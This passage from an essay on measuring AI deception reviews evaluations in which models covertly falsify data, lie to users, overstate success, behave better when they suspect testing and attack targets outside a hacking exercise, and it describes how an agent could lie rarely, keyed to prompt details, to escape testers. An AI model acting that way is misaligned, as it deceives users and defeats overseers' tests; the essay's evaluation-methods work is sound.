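The main version uses the most-likely-output definition, taking "most likely" to mean the most frequent behavior. An agent that lies in 49% of runs therefore has zero bias, and all its lies count as variance. The squared-error version has no such threshold, and Hägele and colleagues report that it gave similar overall results. But it still treats rare lies almost entirely as variance, and neither version distinguishes lies by their cause. An agent that carefully plans a lie in one run out of ten gets the same score as one that lies by accident equally often.

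The metric can also make a model look less coherent as it improves. Suppose a weak model always gets five of ten questions wrong in the same way, and gets the other five wrong in 20% of runs. Variance makes up one sixth of its error. If a stronger model gets each of the ten questions wrong in only 5% of runs, variance makes up all of its error, even though it departs from its usual answer half as often. Graham and colleagues reanalyzed multiple-choice results for three model families using four other measures, such as how often two runs disagree. On the hardest questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest, which casts doubt on the finding that larger models are less coherent on those questions. This problem applies less to the finding about longer reasoning, because the runs that Hägele and colleagues compared were about equally accurate.

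### Contradictions without an excuse

Even a good measure of variation wouldn't show that a model is incoherent. Graham and colleagues point out that a perfectly coherent agent can give conflicting answers because a question is ambiguous or because the agent is indifferent. In a study they cite by Mazeika and colleagues, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices seemed to reveal preferences between nations. But when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

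A neutral option works less well for deception, because "I can't discuss that" is also a way to hide something. A trivial reason to tell the truth works better, such as a note that the manager prefers short answers and that "Yes" will do. This should sway an indifferent agent, but not one that is protecting itself or the company. Lies told out of indifference aren't strategic, since the agent isn't using them to achieve anything. They would still be worrying, because an agent with no preference for honesty might lie as soon as it had a small reason to.

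To exclude both excuses, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and another what the model would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. They sampled each model 20 times per question, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups that contradicted one another. A model that always refused, or always said that it had no preference, counted as consistent. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*, the score for a question is the entropy

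$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

This is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible. If 2 of the 20 contradict the other 18, it is about 0.33.

The 16 frontier models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had an average score of 0.06. Depending on the model, between 71% and 94% of questions produced no contradictions. The researchers compared them with versions of GPT-4.1 given extra training on one narrow kind of example. Safety researchers use such versions as stand-ins for misaligned AI. A version trained to write insecure code scored 0.89. When the researchers asked it 20 times who it was, its answers contained five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1's answers were consistent. When they asked about unintended goals, its stated goal was to seek maximum power in one run and to make the world a better place in another.

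Two of the least coherent versions had also got noticeably worse at math, so part of their inconsistency may come from a general loss of ability. Others contradicted themselves without any such loss. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored coherence in the versions the researchers tried it on.

A high rate of deceptive answers from one of these narrowly trained models is therefore weak evidence of a stable aim to deceive. But the low score for frontier models doesn't show that they never deceive. A model would average 0.06 if it gave 2 contradictory answers out of 20 on about 18% of the questions and none on the rest. Graham and colleagues say that a low score doesn't prove that a model is coherent and that 20 samples can't rule out rare contradictions.

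Strategic lying can also produce contradictions. An agent that admits the trade in 18 runs and denies it in 2 contradicts itself, even if it carefully planned both denials. It helps to look at what the contradictions are about, because a strategic liar should contradict itself mainly about things it has a reason to hide, whereas the insecure-code model also did so about who it was. An agent that is incoherent between runs can still pursue an aim within one of them, and a manager who hears a planned lie is still deceived even if the agent would have told the truth in another run.

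In *The Seeds of Scheming*, Yang (2025) suggests that apparent scheming may instead be weakness of will, in which a model "knows" the right thing to do but gives in to a local temptation. Yang asked eleven models whether scheming was the best course of action, and all of them rejected it, although some had shown scheming behavior in other tests. This doesn't favor weakness of will over scheming, because a schemer would also reject scheming when asked. Yang also ran a small test on 132 mostly factual questions, adding pressure such as "Many people say it's London." Llama 3.1 8B kept its correct answer 86% of the time under greedy decoding and 83% at temperature 0.7, so random draws don't explain most of its lapses. However, changing a factual answer under pressure isn't deception.

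### Deceiving rarely on purpose

A deceptive agent might also choose to lie only rarely so that testers don't catch it. To do this, it would have to keep to a very low rate without help. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that frontier models can act at surprisingly low rates when asked, and that larger and newer models do so more accurately.

Counting runs can give an upper limit on how often such an agent lies, but it can't show whether the agent deliberately keeps the rate low, because accidental lies at the same rate would produce the same counts.

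The pattern of the lies can sometimes help explain why runs differ. An agent might decide when to lie using a detail of its prompt instead of a random draw, for example by lying only when an invoice number ends in 0000. It would then lie in nearly every run on a few prompts and never on the others, and lowering the temperature wouldn't stop it. Testing more prompts would be much more likely to uncover this than repeating the same ones. If the agent instead relies on the decoder's random draws, its lies will be scattered across runs as accidental errors would be, and greedy decoding will usually hide them.

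Comparing runs with and without a reason to lie can also help if the tester has enough of them. With 10,000 runs of each kind, ten lies in the runs with a reason and none in the others would be very unlikely if the two rates were equal. This would be evidence that the lies are strategic, but not that the agent is rationing them to avoid detection. To test for rationing, a tester could tell the agent in some runs that people will review 100 transcripts, and in others that they will review 100,000. A rationing agent should lie less often in the second case, while accidental errors should stay about as common. But an agent that doesn't believe the message, or always keeps to the same low rate, would lie about equally often in both cases, so the test would miss it.

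If a deceptive run turns up, the tester can learn more by regenerating parts of it than by counting more runs. In the trace, the agent might pick a random number and lie only if the number falls below a limit it has set. If the tester regenerates the rest of the run from just after the agent picks the number, and the new endings nearly always contain the lie, that single run is strong evidence that the agent is deliberately lying only rarely. Labels of "honest" or "deceptive" could not provide that evidence, even for a million runs.

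## Applying the definitions to the same models and reporting the result

Published tests usually report deception as a percentage. Some report the percentage of repeated runs on a single prompt in which the model deceived, and others run each prompt once and report the percentage of prompts on which it deceived. These two kinds of percentage can't be compared directly.

### What published tests count

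The distribution definition fits the method in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, a post by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues based on their 2026 paper *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*. They put AI agents in four realistic scenarios where scheming could help the agent survive, gain resources or protect its goals. They ran each version of a scenario 100 times at temperature 1 (50 in one scenario) and counted the runs in which the agent covertly took the misaligned action.

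The rates were near zero for every model except Gemini 3 Pro Preview, even when the agent had the most to gain. Gemini's rate was 3% in a budget scenario. In the three runs behind that figure, the agent worked out that deleting itself was the cheapest option and then falsified the data in its summary for the user. Changes to the agent's instructions, tools and incentives changed this rate substantially.

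| Version of the budget scenario | Gemini 3 Pro's scheming rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 3% |
| With instructions written to provoke scheming | 91% |
| With instructions taken from the Comet browser's agent | 59% |
| Comet instructions, file-editing tool removed | 7% |
| Comet instructions, all tools removed | 63% |
| Comet instructions, no threat of deletion | 3% |

With 100 runs per version, the 95% intervals are about 49% to 69% for the 59% result and 3% to 14% for the 7% result, so the effect of the file-editing tool is unlikely to be due to chance. If we classify the model by its most frequent behavior, it is a schemer with all its tools, honest with one tool missing, and a schemer again with no tools. Hopman and colleagues conclude that no robust underlying goal drives the behavior. But the rate fell to 3% when the agent no longer faced deletion, which suggests that many of its lies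 served a purpose in the original scenario.

*SWE-DeceptionBench* has almost the opposite design, using one response per prompt, at temperature 0 where possible. In half of its tasks, the user asks for something impossible, such as proof from a few tests that a program has no defects. A response counts as deceptive if the model recognizes the problem but presents the request as achievable. Because each prompt gets only one response, the reported rate can't measure the chance of deception on any particular prompt.

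On neutral versions of these tasks, GPT-5.5 deceived on 3 of 120 prompts and Claude Opus 4.8 on 4. When the user added pressure, such as penalties for failure, GPT-5.5's rate rose to 55% and Claude's fell to 1.7%. In the benchmark's other tasks, the user openly asks for help misleading someone else, for example with a report that a failed software release succeeded. A high rate on those tasks shows that a model will help its user deceive others, not that it will deceive its user.

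*SchemeArena* tested five agents on 400 scenarios. To select the scenarios, it first ran several models on each candidate, with a long-term goal and a hint in the prompt, and kept the candidate only if at least one model schemed. It therefore chose its prompts by a kind of many-attempts rule, then reported ordinary rates on them. Those rates were 22 to 32% with the goal, hints and pressure removed, and 74 to 81% for four of the agents when the prompt included a goal. The paper warns against treating these rates as estimates of how often agents scheme in use.

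The judge adds to the uncertainty. Compared with human labels, it had an accuracy of 83.03%, a precision of 83.03% and a recall of 100%. These figures are possible only if the judge labeled every run in the comparison as scheming, including the 17% that people considered innocent. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the judge can recognize an honest run. This matters most for the 22 to 32% figures, where most runs were supposedly honest.

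### Several definitions in one system card

A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models for deception. Apollo put the model in a simulated research project on AI welfare and counted the runs in which it falsified data labels. In its answers to some follow-up questions, Astra also repeated the false claims to a human or held back a correction.

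| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with false labels | 17 of 10,000 | 36 of 100 |
| Rate, with 95% interval | 0.17% (0.10% to 0.27%) | 36% (27% to 46%) |
| Most frequent behavior | Honest labels | Honest labels |
| Chance of at least one case in 100 runs | 16% | almost 100% |
| Chance of at least one case in 10,000 runs | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Neither model is disposed to falsify labels if a disposition is the model's most frequent behavior, but both are if it is any behavior that appears in 10,000 attempts. Only the rate shows that Sol falsified labels about 200 times as often as Astra. If Apollo had run Astra 100 times, as it ran Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsified labels.

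Apollo also ran Astra 20,000 times with an explanation in the prompt of how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and found no false labels. If the true rate had been the same with and without the explanation, the chance that all 17 cases would fall in the 10,000 runs without it is (1/3)<sup>17</sup>, or about one in 130 million. So the falsification depended on whether the prompt included the explanation. This is evidence against random slips, although the explanation may also have made Astra more careful.

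The confidence interval accounts for chance but not for a model that behaves better because it suspects a test. Astra expressed this suspicion in 41 to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on its reasoning-length setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates give no substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

The difference between the two models was twofold, rather than 200-fold, in OpenAI's own simulation of everyday use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, had each model write a new final turn for every task, and used a monitor to flag misaligned behavior, including deception. Astra received 34 serious flags (0.063%) and Sol 73 (0.135%). Minor flags, such as those for overstated success, were far more common, at 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. Astra's rate of misbehavior could therefore be reported as one in seven tasks or one in 1,600, depending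 on whether minor or serious flags are counted.

OpenAI measures attacks on the model over many attempts. The security company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the models read. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, and a 27.0% chance against Sol. Counting repeated attempts makes sense here because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. But a user who might be deceived usually asks once and believes the answer.

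Anthropic also reports that certain unwanted actions, aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions from Claude Mythos 5.1, and that it found no long-horizon strategic deception. It says, too, that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. These findings are compatible because the monitoring rate covers all monitored completions, while the honesty comparison covers only prompts that push the model to lie.

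For many of its alignment results, OpenAI states the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons, but not the temperature. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 50,000 published results on all kinds of benchmarks and found that 93.9% didn't state the temperature. In the 180 cases it found where a developer and an outside evaluator had both published results for the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test and the developers supplied none. Omitting the temperature does little harm when a model runs at only one temperature, but for an open model it can hide a difference as large as the one Aithos found for DeepSeek.

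### Three models that change places

Suppose a tester has 100 prompts and three models. Model A deceives in 1% of runs on every prompt. Model B always deceives on one prompt and never on the other 99. Model C deceives in 40% of runs on every prompt. In each case a single token determines whether the model deceives, so greedy decoding takes the more likely option.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
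|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers in one greedy run per prompt | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Average deception rate at temperature 1 | 1% | 1% | 40% |
| Chance of any deception in 100 runs on one randomly chosen prompt | 63% | 1% | almost 100% |
| Chance of any deception in one run on each of the 100 prompts | 63% | 100% | almost 100% |
| Chance of any deception in 100 runs on each of the 100 prompts | almost 100% | 100% | almost 100% |

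The greedy test classifies only B as deceptive, although C deceives 40 times as often as B. The average rate is much higher for C than for the other two, but it doesn't distinguish A from B. With 100 attempts, A looks much worse than B if the tester uses them all on one prompt, but better than B if the tester spreads them across prompts. A claim about what happened "in 100 attempts" is therefore incomplete without the number of prompts. With 10,000 runs, all three models count as deceptive.

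Whether A or B is more dangerous depends on how often the one prompt that sets B off comes up in real use. B deceives in 20% of real conversations if that prompt makes up a fifth of them, and in none if it never comes up. A's rate stays at 1% however people use it. B's deception may be easier to fix once someone has found the prompt, because a developer can train against it or block it, while A has no single prompt to target.

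Comparisons between real models also depend on how they are tested. The unlearning method LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO when judged on one answer but more when judged on 128, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on harmful answers under greedy decoding but not after 10,000 samples. Agreeing on a decoder and a number of attempts would have prevented both changes. It would not have stopped the near-tie between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on impossible software requests from becoming a wide gap, because only the prompts changed.

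### The judge can reorder the models too

In *ASSERT*, a Microsoft study, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) repeated one test of deception under many settings. A simulated user held 120 six-turn conversations with GPT-5.5, challenging its claims or asking it to vouch for them. A judge model then checked ten criteria, such as whether GPT-5.5 had fabricated evidence or failed to admit uncertainty. A conversation failed if it violated any criterion that applied. In the baseline test, 18% failed.

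With 120 conversations, the 95% interval from sampling error is roughly 12% to 26%. Regenerating the conversations three times gave failure rates between 13% and 18%. Changing the simulated user from Grok 4.3 to GPT-5.5 cut the rate to under 10%, as did telling the judge to flag only unambiguous evidence. The researchers then had three models judge conversations with those same three models.

| Model tested | Failures, judged by GPT-5.5 | Failures, judged by Claude Opus 4.7 | Failures, judged by Grok 4.3 |
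|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 3% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 33% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude each look the most honest when they are the judge. When Grok is the judge, all three models look almost perfectly honest. The judges all scored the same conversations, so the change in ranking can't come from the decoding method.

Two judges can also report similar rates while flagging mostly different conversations. For the conversations with GPT-5.5, the GPT-5.5 and Claude judges reported rates of 18% and 20%, but both flagged only 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged. The Claude judge more often flagged mild concessions under pressure from the user, while the GPT-5.5 judge more often flagged literal factual errors.

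The rule that one violation fails the whole conversation is a many-attempts rule applied to the judge. Fogliato and colleagues point out that false alarms add up in the same way as rare lies. If a judge wrongly flagged each criterion 2% of the time, independently, and all ten applied, 18% of honest conversations would fail, which matches the baseline result. An error rate this small per criterion could therefore produce the baseline, though the match doesn't prove that the baseline consists of false alarms.

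### Making or checking a claim

A claim that a model is disposed to deceive should answer seven questions. The same list works for checking someone else's claim.

1. Which model? Give the exact version, and say whether the test included a system prompt, filters or a scorer that picks among runs. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, for example, not the released product.
2. Which decoder? Give the temperature, any cut-off on unlikely tokens, and the reasoning effort.
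3. Which prompts? Say where they came from, how the tester selected them and which tools the agent had. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 falsified logs in 3.4% of cases when the prompt simply gave it a goal, and in 21% when the prompt said that nothing else mattered.
4. How many runs? Give the number of prompts and the number of runs on each, and say whether the tester fixed both in advance.
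5. What counts as deception? State the rule, who or what applied it, and how often people agreed, separately for honest and deceptive runs.
6. What is the rate, and what is its interval? If each prompt had several runs, the interval for an average over prompts has to allow for differences between prompts.
7. How does the deception spread over the prompts? Give at least the share of prompts with any deceptive run and the highest rate on a single prompt.

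A claim of *strategic* deception also needs a comparison with runs in which the model had no reason to lie. Without one, the seven answers describe false statements whose cause is unknown.

"Model X schemes" answers none of these questions. For an invented trading agent, a better version would be:

At temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off, version 2.1 of model X lied to its manager about an insider trade in 40 of 1,000 runs (4.0%, 95% interval 2.9% to 5.4%). We ran each of 100 variants of the scenario ten times. The model lied in 34 of the variants, and at most three times in any one. A judge model flagged denials of the trade, and two people confirmed all 40 lies and found no lies it had missed in 200 other runs. In 1,000 runs with no illegal trade to hide, model X never lied about its trading.

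The spread shows that this model is more like A than B. If it had a 4% chance of lying on every version, we would expect at least one lie on about 34 of the 100. If it had lied all ten times on each of four versions, the rate would still be 4.0%, but the interval would be wider and the advice to the developer would be quite different.

The reported result no longer includes the word "schemes" because the test doesn't show an unintended aim. To justify the word, the tester would need evidence of one, such as lies that continue after the instructions make clear that honesty comes first.

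A headline or summary can shorten a result if it keeps the number and the setting. For example, "Gemini 3 Pro schemes" could become "Gemini 3 Pro covertly falsified data in 3 of 100 runs of one budget scenario at temperature 1". Likewise, "Model Y doesn't scheme" should become "Model Y did not scheme in 100 runs of this prompt, so its rate there is probably below 3%".

### Thresholds for different purposes

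For a release decision, the threshold should be based on the number of runs expected in use and the number of deceptions the developer or customer could tolerate. If a bank expects *N* conversations a year and could tolerate *K* deceptive ones, the highest acceptable rate is *K*/*N*. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below that takes about 3*N*/*K* test runs with no deception in any of them.

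| Bank's tolerance, with 100,000 conversations a year | Highest acceptable rate | Clean test runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 misleading answers about opening hours | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10 misleading answers about fees | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| A 5% chance of even one concealed fraud | 0.00005% | 6 million |

The runs should use prompts like those the bank's customers write, preferably with one run on each of many prompts. Six million runs are impractical for an agent that takes hours per run. In that case the bank would need forecasts of rare behavior, monitoring that can stop the agent, or a product in which the agent can't conceal a fraud. A greedy test can't support any of the figures in the table unless the bank also deploys the model at temperature 0.

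A comparison between models should use the average rate, with the same prompts, judge and decoder for each model, or each model's normal decoder if the comparison is between products. Small differences between low rates take many runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 independent runs per model, compared with fewer than 400 for rates of 40% and 50%. Fogliato and colleagues say that a gap between models probably shouldn't be decisive if it is smaller than the shift caused by a reasonable change of judge or simulated user. By that standard, much of their own ranking of three models would not be decisive.

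How often a model deceives matters less when the purpose is to explain its aims. Astra's 17 cases in 10,000 runs would hardly affect a ranking, but comparing them with the 20,000 clean runs helps show what prompts the falsification. A 40% rate with no comparison is less useful for that purpose.

Similar comparisons can show that an alarming rate has a mundane cause. In a simulated hacking exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, also reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, sometimes using fake identities to deceive software developers. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Unclear limits therefore explain most of the attacks in the first set of runs. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the 2 attacks in the second set, so those runs would need individual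 study.

Greedy decoding is still useful for checking software updates and for products that run at temperature 0. For the other purposes, it is at best a first check that takes little compute.

### Is the disposition then relative to the tester?

If testers choose the prompts, the decoder, the judge and a threshold that suits their purpose, "disposed to deceive" may seem to describe the tester's choices as much as the model. Two testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same weights, and a developer could pick whichever verdict it liked.

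The best reply is that the tester chooses only what to measure. Once someone has specified a prompt, a decoder and a rule for judging deception, the model's elicitation probability is a fact that anyone with access can estimate. Model B deceives on its one prompt whether or not a tester includes that prompt. Fragility is similar, since a glass may survive a fall onto carpet but break on tile. Someone who tests only on carpet learns something true about the glass, but would be wrong to report that it doesn't break.

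Some comparisons don't depend on how the tester weights the prompts. *SWE-DeceptionBench* has six combinations of task type and incentive. Claude Opus 4.8's rate is at most 3.3% in all six, and that of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, is at least 80%, so Claude's overall rate is lower under any weighting. If two models' rates cross from one kind of prompt to another, as A's and B's do, there is no single ranking, and it is more accurate to report where the rates cross than to force one.

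The reply works less well for the judge. Two careful judges can disagree about whether a mild concession to a pushy user is deceptive, and more runs won't settle the disagreement. A report can partly address this by giving separate rates for concessions and for false statements of fact. People who disagree about what counts as "deceptive" can then still agree on how often each happened.

Testers can still choose conditions that make a model look less deceptive. Fixing the prompts, decoder and judge before seeing any results makes this harder, and so does publishing the rates under several reasonable alternatives. Using an outside tester with unpublished prompts makes it harder still, because the developer can't train the model to pass that test.
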